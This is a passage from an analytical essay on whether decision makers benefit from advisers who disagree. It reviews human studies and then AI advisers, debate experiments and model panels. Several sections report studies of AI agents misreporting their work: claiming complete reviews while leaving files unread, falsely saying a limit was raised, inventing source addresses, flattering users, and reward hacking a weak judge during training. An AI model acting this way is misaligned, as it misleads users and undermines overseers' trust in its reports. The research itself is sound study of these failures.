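Important cases could attract both longer opinions and more dissents, so Epstein and colleagues adjusted for the term, the subject and how often later courts cited the opinion. After this adjustment, one dissenting opinion in the 335 argued cases added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if the majority mentioned the dissent. Otherwise, the increase was only 277 words and could easily have been due to chance. Two or more dissenting opinions added about 1,360 words even when the majority did not mention them.

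Epstein and colleagues explain these figures by assuming that judges would rather avoid extra work and that a dissent forces the majority's author to revise the opinion to answer it, so the extra words measure a burden the dissenter has imposed on colleagues. In Che and Kartik's account, by contrast, the author writes more because the audience is hard to convince.

The figures for a single dissent fit the first explanation better, since the majority opinion is reliably longer only when it includes a reply to the dissent. Two or more dissents could mean a divided audience or a difficult case, and citations measure difficulty only roughly. In any case, the length of an opinion is a poor measure of search, because a longer opinion may contain new research or just more rebuttal of the other side.

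The same data show how much disagreement can go unexpressed. At least one justice dissents in about 62% of Supreme Court cases, but Epstein and colleagues found dissents in fewer than 8% of a sample of published decisions from the federal courts of appeals. Appeals courts usually sit in panels of three rather than nine, which gives fewer opportunities for dissent, but the researchers estimate that this explains only part of the difference. They attribute much of the rest to *dissent aversion*. Appeals judges have heavier caseloads, and sometimes go along with a decision they disagree with to save effort and stay on good terms. An organisation could likewise appoint people with different opinions and see no benefit because they keep their disagreements to themselves.

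### Do people read silence correctly?

There is better evidence on withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback.

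*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a similar contrast in an experiment where a researcher can use private information to select a favourable sample and so win an evaluator's approval. Researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, but evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

These senders and researchers had an interest in a particular outcome. Neither experiment tests Che and Kartik's more unusual prediction, that an adviser who merely disagrees will hide moderately unwelcome results and show very unwelcome ones.

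If decision makers are too trusting, the prejudice effect is weaker in practice than in the model. To see how much this matters in the engineers' example, suppose the chief engineer assumes that silence means her adviser found nothing, so she stays at 0, and her adviser knows that she will. The table compares her expected loss in this case with the earlier results for private search.

| Adviser | Her loss if she reads silence correctly | Her loss if she takes silence at face value |
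|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Different opinion (μ = 1) | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| Stake in the decision (b = 2) | 0.884 | 0.912 |

The adviser with a different opinion no longer has to worry about her suspicion, so his chance of finding a signal falls from 36% to 34%. He still wants to persuade her and is still more useful to her than a like-minded adviser. The adviser with a stake loses more of his motivation, and his chance falls from 40% to 35%. He also gets away with hiding every result she would find discouraging, so she would now do slightly better with a like-minded adviser. An adviser with a different opinion is therefore still worth choosing even if she is quite naive, but one with a large stake may not be.

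The finding about feedback adds to the difficulty that Dekel and colleagues raised. People seem to need repeated experience to learn what silence means, and the same experience would tend to shrink their difference of opinion. If a difference of opinion lasts, the decision maker may therefore have had little chance to learn what her adviser's silence means.

### Do groups with real dissent decide better?

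Psychologists have studied dissent mostly in groups that discuss a question and reach a decision together. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one as devil's advocates. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the three.

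Che and Kartik suggest that playing devil's advocate can make a debating partner work harder, provided that he does not know what the advocate really thinks. He then has to take the opposing view seriously, whereas he would have nobody to persuade if he knew that she already agreed with him. In the version of the experiment closest to this case, the group did not know the advocate's opinion, and the advocate was still less effective than a real dissenter. This fits the theory, since a partner who suspects that the advocate is pretending has less reason to work than one who knows that the disagreement is real, though the result does not show that an assigned advocate is useless.

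Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied how dissent affects a group's use of information it already has. In their 2006 experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers gave each member only some of the facts, and nobody could identify the best candidate without combining them. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate, and more often still when one had. The groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively, which accounted for much of their advantage.

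This need not contradict Che and Kartik's prediction that people with different opinions reveal less to each other. The participants had only recently formed their preferences, from a sheet of facts, and had little reason to defend them by hiding what they knew. Dissent also helped in a way that Che and Kartik's model leaves out. In the model, a like-minded adviser reveals everything he knows, but members of real groups who agree may not bother to exchange information because they think the matter is settled.

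Outside the laboratory, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of Wikipedia edits in a 2019 study. They estimated editors' political leanings from how much each had contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Articles with a balanced mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors tended to be of higher quality than those whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political articles, but it also appeared in articles on social issues and science. The mixed teams also had longer debates, more focused on substance, on the pages where editors discuss their changes.

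People who want to persuade each other can be expected to have longer debates. Wikipedia is also a favourable setting for disagreement, because editors can check each other's sources and anyone can add what someone else has left out. But volunteers choose which articles to edit, so the editors who stay to argue with their political opponents may be unusually patient or well informed, and good articles may attract a wider range of editors.

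### Separating incentives from knowledge

None of these group studies separates the effect of disagreement on effort from the benefit of different knowledge. A conservative editor on a mostly liberal team has a reason to look for better sources, but she may also know sources that the others do not. If the article improves, the cause could be her search, her existing knowledge, or both.

Participants in the experiment on job candidates could not look for new facts, so extra search cannot explain why dissent helped. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether dissent would have made them search. The sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiment may have made others think harder by arguing with more conviction than the devil's advocates. That would be an effect on the people who hear a dissenter, whereas Che and Kartik's claim is about how hard the dissenter himself works.

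The reason dissenters help matters when choosing an adviser. If they help mainly because they know different things, the chief engineer should look for someone with a different background, even if he shares her opinion. But if they help because they want to persuade her, she should look for someone who disagrees, even if he has the same training.

An experiment could separate the two by adapting Agranov and Detkova's method. Suppose a decision maker thinks a statement has a 20% chance of being true. The experimenter pairs her with an adviser who puts the chance at either 20% or 80%, and tells the adviser her estimate. Both kinds of adviser are equally unsure whether the statement is true. The adviser can buy her a hint that is right 75% of the time, but can't tell her anything else. She and the adviser then each lose the squared difference between her final estimate and the truth, which counts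 as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

According to the theory, the hint is worth about five times as much to an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker as to one who agrees with her. If the advisers who disagreed paid more for it, any benefit to her could not come from their knowing different things, because they can pass on only the hint. In a second version, the experimenter could let advisers see the hint before deciding whether to show it to her. That would measure how much she still gains from the extra effort when advisers are free to hide what they find.

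## Whether AI advisers meet the conditions of the argument

Suppose the chief engineer's colleague moves to another firm and she consults AI systems in his place. These systems use large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Such a model is called an *agent* when other software lets it open files, search the web or run the test rig. One system predicts that the first technology will win, and another rates the two about equally promising, as she does.

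Che and Kartik's argument implies that she might do better with the one that disagrees. But it assumes that the adviser has his own opinion, which she knows, and cares which decision she makes. It also assumes that effort is a burden to him, that she cannot observe it, and that he can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Any of these assumptions could fail when the adviser is software.

### Does the system have a stable opinion?

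Most current models give much the same answer when someone repeats a question. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged replies to online posts three times. For seven of them, any two rounds agreed on at least 86% of the judgements. Rewording a question makes only a little more difference. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), four out of five wordings usually led to the same verdict.

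The answers change more when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some of the questions were factual, such as which country has the higher life expectancy. Even on these, about half of the rankings of individual countries differed significantly between at least two of the tasks, compared with 89% on matters of taste. The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to the task.

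The results on politics are similarly mixed. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues. Some of the models' positions changed with the style of the prompt, while others did not. When asked about disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in.

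Other information in a conversation can also make a model drop a belief. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* that models often retracted more than half of their beliefs when made-up statements about unfamiliar things were introduced. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two beliefs a model holds with the same probability can also differ in how far they move under challenge. So the chief engineer would need to know both a system's opinion and how firmly the system holds it. She can question it as often as she likes, which few colleagues would tolerate, but she should do so within the task she means to give it.

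She could also write an opinion into the prompt, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cites evidence that such assigned personas drift as the text gets longer. Also, a dissenter in the model searches because he expects the evidence to favour him, whereas a system instructed to believe in the first technology might write like an optimist without expecting better test results. She could check by asking it to forecast the rig's reading before the test. It should forecast 1 if it really holds the opinion μ = 1, but may forecast something nearer 0 if it is only playing a part.

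### Does it care which decision she takes?

The persuasion motive works only if the adviser is more satisfied the closer the decision-maker's action is to the one he thinks right. Current models do not reliably order outcomes in this way. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used 100 statements describing outcomes, each written in seven versions from least to most attractive. Models then chose between each version and 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more attractive version of a statement at least as often as a less attractive one.

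OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept to this order in 41% of the comparisons when it answered at once and in 59% when it reasoned first. A smaller version of the model did better, reaching 74% after reasoning. The test is strict, because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. It also did not involve giving advice. Still, the results give the chief engineer little reason to assume that a system's concern for her decision is steady enough to make it work harder.

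### Who pays for the effort?

A human adviser bears the burden of his own search, but the user of an AI system pays for its computing time and can buy more. However, she is buying a number of actions, while p in the model is the chance of finding something.

Agents may gain nothing from extra actions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents consulted a source that kept failing. With a known budget of eight actions, they typically answered at the eighth, and with a budget of sixteen, at the sixteenth. Under the larger budget, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source but were no more successful. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents and found only a weak link between how much they searched and how good their answers were. The agents often found useful evidence early but kept searching.

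Agents also stop too soon. In the shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), the best product was hard to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 runs on the hardest set, and in all of them it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable but inferior product. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled long cases on behalf of patients. Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished, while only about a fifth reached the limit on actions.

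The user can counteract this. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a separate program that prevents an agent from finishing on weak grounds, which makes it search further. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes setting a standard for sufficient evidence before each step of the research begins.

In the model, disagreement makes the adviser work harder only because the adviser weighs what more searching would bring against the effort it would take. An agent that stops when its budget runs out, or at the first acceptable result, does not seem to make that comparison, so a different opinion might not change how long it searches.

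### Does it report what it did?

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

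The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower for easier work. Other studies find similar problems. In *BABA-Bench*, 32% of the reports that clearly claimed completion were false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all, although the page still requested only 100. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures that users reported involved an agent misstating what it had done.

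Most of this is hidden effort rather than hidden evidence. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, but only 2% of the others. So for about four in five of the defects they missed, the agents had not read all the relevant lines. Nothing in the study suggests that they left out the remaining defects, whose lines they had read, because of an opinion. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines research papers written by AI agents, mentions two case studies that found selective reporting. Selective reporting is closer to what Che and Kartik's adviser does, though a system might select results for reasons other than a difference of opinion.

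Falsely claiming to have checked everything can do more damage than saying nothing. If the chief engineer hears that a system reviewed every test log and found no fault, she will take this as evidence that the rig works. In the model, an adviser who found nothing cannot prove it, so the chief engineer never relies on such a claim.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. Claiming to have finished a tedious job takes almost no work compared with finishing it. OpenAI says it reduced false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete runs. If training does reward reports for looking complete, these systems resemble the experts in Shen's model, who want to be hired and do not care which decision follows.

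### Can it invent evidence?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten AI systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed. The worst was a research agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited about 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 had probably never existed.

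These were systems from 2024 and 2025. When three models could use a program that tests whether a web address exists, fewer than 1% of the addresses in their final answers were broken. But a working address may lead to a page that does not support the claim. An AI system's report is therefore hard evidence only if the chief engineer, or a program she trusts, can check it against the source. The rig's own output qualifies if it reaches her directly rather than through the system's summary.

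### When the leader can buy the search

What this means for her choice of system is an inference from the model, not an experimental finding. Suppose that computing makes the search a tenth as costly as the colleague's effort, and that she pays the bill. With σ₀² = σ₁² = 1 as before, a signal reduces her expected loss by 0.5, so she should buy a chance of

p = 1 − 1/√(1 + 0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.59

If she can check that she gets what she pays for, she does not need the system to have a persuasion motive. The system's opinion no longer affects its effort, so the fixed-effort result applies and she should choose the like-minded system, which hides nothing. The table gives her expected loss, excluding the cost of the search, and rounds the chance she pays for to 60%. The last two rows repeat the figures for human advisers and hold only if the system responds to incentives as the colleague did.

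| | Like-minded system | System with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the search, the system chooses what to show | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| She buys the search and sees every result | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The system chooses its effort and what to show | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| The system chooses its effort, she sees every result | 0.91 | 0.83 |

She doesn't need to know the system's opinion exactly when she buys the search. If she mistook the system with μ = 1 for a like-minded one and took its silence to mean it had found nothing, her loss in the first row would still be about 0.76. Her suspicion of the colleague mattered more because it made him work harder.

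A system that disagrees might waste her money, because she pays for its extra effort, whereas the colleague's cost her nothing. Suppose the system decides how much computing time to use, she sees every result, and it gives her bill the same weight as she does. A like-minded system would stop at the 59% chance of a signal that she would have bought herself, and her loss including the bill would be 0.79. A system with μ = 1 would act as if a signal were worth 1.25, which would raise the chance to 73% and her total loss to 0.83.

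If she cannot check the work, the last two rows apply, and she may do better with an agent that disagrees with her. An agent that stops on the first page and reports a thorough search is choosing its own effort, whatever she paid for. But disagreement helps her only if it makes the agent read further. If the agent would stop at the same point whatever its opinion, its effort is hidden but fixed, and she should again prefer the like-minded system.

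### What a search log changes

A complete log of what the system looked for and found would turn private search into public search and so remove the loss from hidden findings. In the table, this would move her from the first row to the second, or from the third to the fourth. The log would also show how far the search went, so she could order more searching if it stopped early.

Smyth and colleagues found the unread files by matching the text of each file against a record of everything the agent's tools had returned. They did not need to ask a model whether it had done the work. The software that runs the tools has to keep this record where the agent cannot falsify it.

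Even a log leaves some effort hidden, because it lists the questions an agent asked but not the better ones it could have asked. Its length is also a poor measure of quality. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, the best agents made far fewer redundant queries than the others.

Showing people everything may not help them either, because real readers, unlike the decision maker in the model, do not always ignore unhelpful information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system trained to judge when supporting information would improve a person's decision. On standard datasets, showing the information only in those cases worked better than showing all of it or none. In two studies with human users, the benefit varied with the task. The chief engineer might do best to read a short report and keep the whole log for checking, provided that she or a trusted program does check it.

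### Like-minded and flattering systems

A like-minded system starts from the chief engineer's opinion and shows her whatever it finds, including results that prove her wrong. A flattering system tells her what she wants to hear. The two may sound alike, since both agree with her at the start.

A flattering system is a much worse adviser than a like-minded one. Suppose it has the same 60% chance of finding a signal but shows her only results between −1 and 1, which leave her close to her original view. She would see about half of what it found, but her expected loss would be 0.98, compared with 1.00 with no adviser and 0.70 with the like-minded system. Because the flattering system hides both good and bad news about the first technology, she can't tell from its silence which way she is wrong.

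She could tell a flattering system from a like-minded one by describing her opinion differently on different occasions. Only the flattering system would change its view to match. She could also use the method of Smyth and colleagues by planting in the files a result that contradicts her opinion and checking whether it appears in the report.

### Who chooses the system

In Che and Kartik's model, the decision maker chooses an adviser before he searches and cannot replace him afterwards. But the chief engineer can read a system's report and, if she dislikes it, try another. Suppose she favours the first technology, the second is better, and each system runs its own test that is right 75% of the time. A single report has a 25% chance of supporting her mistake. If she consults three systems and listens to any that agrees with her, the chance that she finds support for it rises to 58%. To avoid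 this, she would have to choose her advisers in advance and count all their reports.

Often somebody else chooses the decision maker's AI adviser. A purchasing department picks the supplier, and the supplier decides how the model behaves by default. Alali and colleagues found that different models often take opposite sides on the same issue, so a firm that picks a model may also be picking its opinions without meaning to.

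If many leaders choose systems that agree with them, the harm depends on whether those systems search properly and report honestly. Suppose two leaders with different opinions each use a like-minded system that reports everything it finds. If the leaders set the search effort so that each system has a 60% chance of finding evidence, there is only a 16% chance that neither leader learns anything new and they disagree as much as before. If the systems choose their own effort as a human adviser would, that chance rises to 67%. If the systems flatter the leaders, even successful searches will do little to reduce their disagreement.

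Che and Kartik expect very confident leaders to choose advisers whose views are close to their own. Such leaders could easily mistake a flattering AI system for a competent one. How leaders actually choose among AI systems whose opinions they know seems to be an open question.

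## What experiments with disagreeing AI advisers show

Researchers have often set AI systems to disagree in front of a person or another system, usually to find out how someone could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In most of these experiments, the researchers tell each system which side to take, so the systems resemble the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model more than Che and Kartik's dissenter. Most experiments score only the final answer, though a few also record the evidence or arguments that the systems supplied. No experiment seems to have measured whether a system searches harder because it disagrees, or to have used a real leader or official as the decision maker. The people who made decisions were mostly paid participants from online panels.

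### Debates between two systems

In an AI *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks an answer. The judge is a person or a weaker model, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

The first experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave debaters the same advantage and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton,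 Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. But when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, the judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. Each person judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from systems based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The systems could cite the same kinds of sources in debate and in consultancy. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

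Rahman and colleagues also recorded whether the single system had argued for or against the judge's first answer, so their study bears more directly on the chief engineer's question than most do.

| Position of the single system | Sessions | Judges right at first | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge and was right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Agreed with the judge and was wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
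| Opposed the judge and was right | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Opposed the judge and was wrong | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

Judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% after they heard an opposing system. They changed their answer in about 60% of these sessions, compared with 14% when the system agreed with them, so stubbornness does not explain the drop. Accuracy fell because most judges had been right at first, which meant that a system opposing them was usually wrong. If judges had kept switching at the same rates, opposition would have raised accuracy overall if the system had been right in more than about 40% of the cases where it opposed them, but it was right in 37%. A system that objected only when it had found evidence against the judge should be right more often, but these systems had to argue the side they were given.

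A larger and more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), again favours debate for human judges. Its 507 participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. With a single consultant, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve. With 507 people spread over five conditions, the final gap of about nine points between the two groups could easily be chance.

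AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. But the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, fell by similar amounts after debates between two advisers (from 85.3% to 78.9%) and after consultancy with one (from 84.4% to 76.6%).

### More evidence or only more argument

Debaters can help a judge by revealing facts or by arguing over facts the judge already has. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the hidden-passage experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful lines, which a single honest adviser could also have done.

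In their own experiment, one model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden, and no model had to defend an assigned answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

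Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. It could point to something they could check, such as an input on which the program failed. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked far less after hearing the critic, treating the objection as an opinion to report. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a chief engineer would be wise to test whether a critic spots mistakes she misses before using it.

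Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's first response, and this made no measurable difference. In these tasks, a single independent objection provided nearly all the benefit, and the later rounds added arguments but no useful evidence. The critic supplied something close to hard evidence, but the experiment did not vary how strongly the critic disagreed, so it cannot show whether disagreement made the critic look harder.

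Opposition can also affect what a system learns during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model to solve mathematical problems, using a weaker model as the judge that determined its rewards. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, the judge remained reliable and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But unless the training limits what the critic can do, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

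### How often different models make the same mistake

A leader might also consult several models from different companies, hoping that they will catch each other's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A chief engineer may therefore have trouble finding a dissenting system as capable as her usual one.

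Suppose she asks three systems which technology is better, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If all three give the same answer for shared reasons in half of all cases, and err independently in the rest, the majority is right only 85% of the time. Even if she added more systems like these, the majority would never be right more than 90% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that such a limit exists whenever every pair of models has equally correlated errors.

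Votes among real models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Someone who could tell which model to believe on each question would benefit greatly from the panel, but counting votes does not show which model that is.

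Choosing only strong models for the panel helps a little. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, the best model and a panel of the best three both scored 90.0%, while panels of the best five and best seven scored 91.1%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested something closer to a business decision by asking models to forecast how new ventures would turn out. The best model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.69 for the combined forecasts of the best three.

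These comparisons assume that the leader already knows which model is best. If she does not, a panel protects her against choosing a poor one. A mixed panel may also beat repeated runs of a single model of similar accuracy, because its members are less likely to make the same errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. But a mixed panel's advantage almost disappeared on two difficult benchmarks in mathematics and science.

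### Discussion and early agreement

When AI systems vote, they answer separately. If they can read each other's answers, they can correct each other, but they also tend to follow the majority. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents through twelve rounds of discussion. Between 94% and 99% of the groups that started out divided became unanimous, compared with only about 36% when the agents reconsidered their answers separately. When groups that began split two to one later agreed, they chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

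Such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports 200 discussions among copies of the same model. The majority was right at the start in 152 of them. Discussion turned six of these right answers into wrong ones and corrected five of the 48 wrong ones, so the panel was right 151 times after discussion.

A model can also state the majority's answer while its internal workings still contain the reasoning behind its own. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined models that had given in to a unanimous group. In all four models tested, it found internal traces of the intermediate fact that had led to the model's first answer. This resembles the appeals judges who go along with a decision they disagree with, though it does not show that the models had any reason for giving in. When several systems agree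 after a discussion, a leader should check what each one answered beforehand.

Mixing models seems to reduce the majority's influence. When Carro and colleagues let panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate they had read, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of one model. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer less often in mixed panels than in single-model panels (11.1% of the time against 16.5%) and a wrong answer more often (27.8% against 8.6%). *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also finds that groups of different agents are less likely to settle on a shared mistake. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

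### Disagreement by instruction and by training

Telling a model to take another view is much easier than finding one that already holds it, and it does change what the model says. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly without instructions, but only 13% when its prompt gave it a false general belief, and 8% after it had also read a debate between both sides. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reconciling these instructions. A model told to disagree may therefore keep disagreeing when the evidence is against it.

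Assigned personalities also do little to improve discussions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gave models value profiles drawn from surveys of real people. The models' opinions then differed more at the start than people's did (a score of 27.7, compared with about 18.8), but their discussions did not improve on the study's main measure. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), agents with different assigned roles did about as well by simply voting as by debating.

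Sincerity affects how well a model argues, as it did in the human experiments on devil's advocates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive to judges when they defend a view they already hold than when they defend an assigned one. The questions had no agreed right answer, so the more persuasive arguments did not necessarily bring the judges closer to the truth.

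Combining models with different training does not always improve results either, because a model that disagrees may be worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen and Llama models discussing hard arithmetic problems together reached the right answer 33.7% of the time, while Qwen models discussing them only with each other did so 58.8% of the time. Llama and Ministral models did better together, at 62.0%, than either did with copies of itself, but this advantage did not carry over to a second set of questions. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) finds that mixed groups of small models mostly score between the best and worst single-model groups. Che and Kartik assume that all available advisers are equally able, which may not be true of real models.

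### People advised by a devil's advocate

People who consult an AI system can err by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), people made decisions with a system that recommended an answer, one that only supplied analysis, or one that played devil's advocate by challenging their view. The devil's advocate made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to ignore it when it was right.

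*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found in three experiments that when people always saw a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation, they relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion, some of them avoided bad advice without rejecting more good advice. The experiments measured people's decisions and did not record whether the second adviser had found anything new.

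Carro and colleagues tested a setup closer to a leader with two opposed advisers. After reading a debate, each person discussed the question with two AI systems, one assigned to argue for each answer. Accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1% after the discussion, and the increase could be due to chance. The systems had no new sources to consult, so they could only argue further about what the person had already read.

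### Systems that flatter

A flattering AI system does the opposite of a dissenter, so one might expect it to entrench its user's existing view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to charitable giving. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI system before deciding. The system gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it.

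Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. On tasks with a correct answer, the conversations also made people somewhat more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the system's replies, though slanted, contained enough information to outweigh the flattery. When they made the system more flattering, the effect shrank, but people still did not end up further apart than they would have with no conversation.

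*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating the effect of choosing evidence from the effect of argument. The AI system did more harm in this experiment. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. The system then gave them more examples. Depending on the condition, its instructions were to confirm their guess, contradict it or choose at random, and when it followed these instructions, its examples always obeyed the rule.

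| How the system chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions except to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| At random, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |

An ordinary chatbot helped people no more than one told to confirm their guesses. A chatbot that contradicted their guesses helped more, and one that ignored the guesses and gave random examples helped most. This may be because a contradicting example only has to disprove one guess. If someone thinks the numbers rise by two, the example 2, 8, 14 proves them wrong but still lets them think that the numbers rise in equal steps. A random example such as 14, 6, 40 would rule out both ideas. For the chief engineer, this favours a system that shows her everything it finds over one that picks results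 to contradict her, as long as both search equally hard.

The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's system mentioned points on both sides, which participants could weigh against what they already knew. Batista and Griffiths's system controlled nearly all the evidence that people saw, so they had little chance to discover their mistake when its choice of examples was slanted. Flattery is therefore probably most harmful when a leader has no other source of information.

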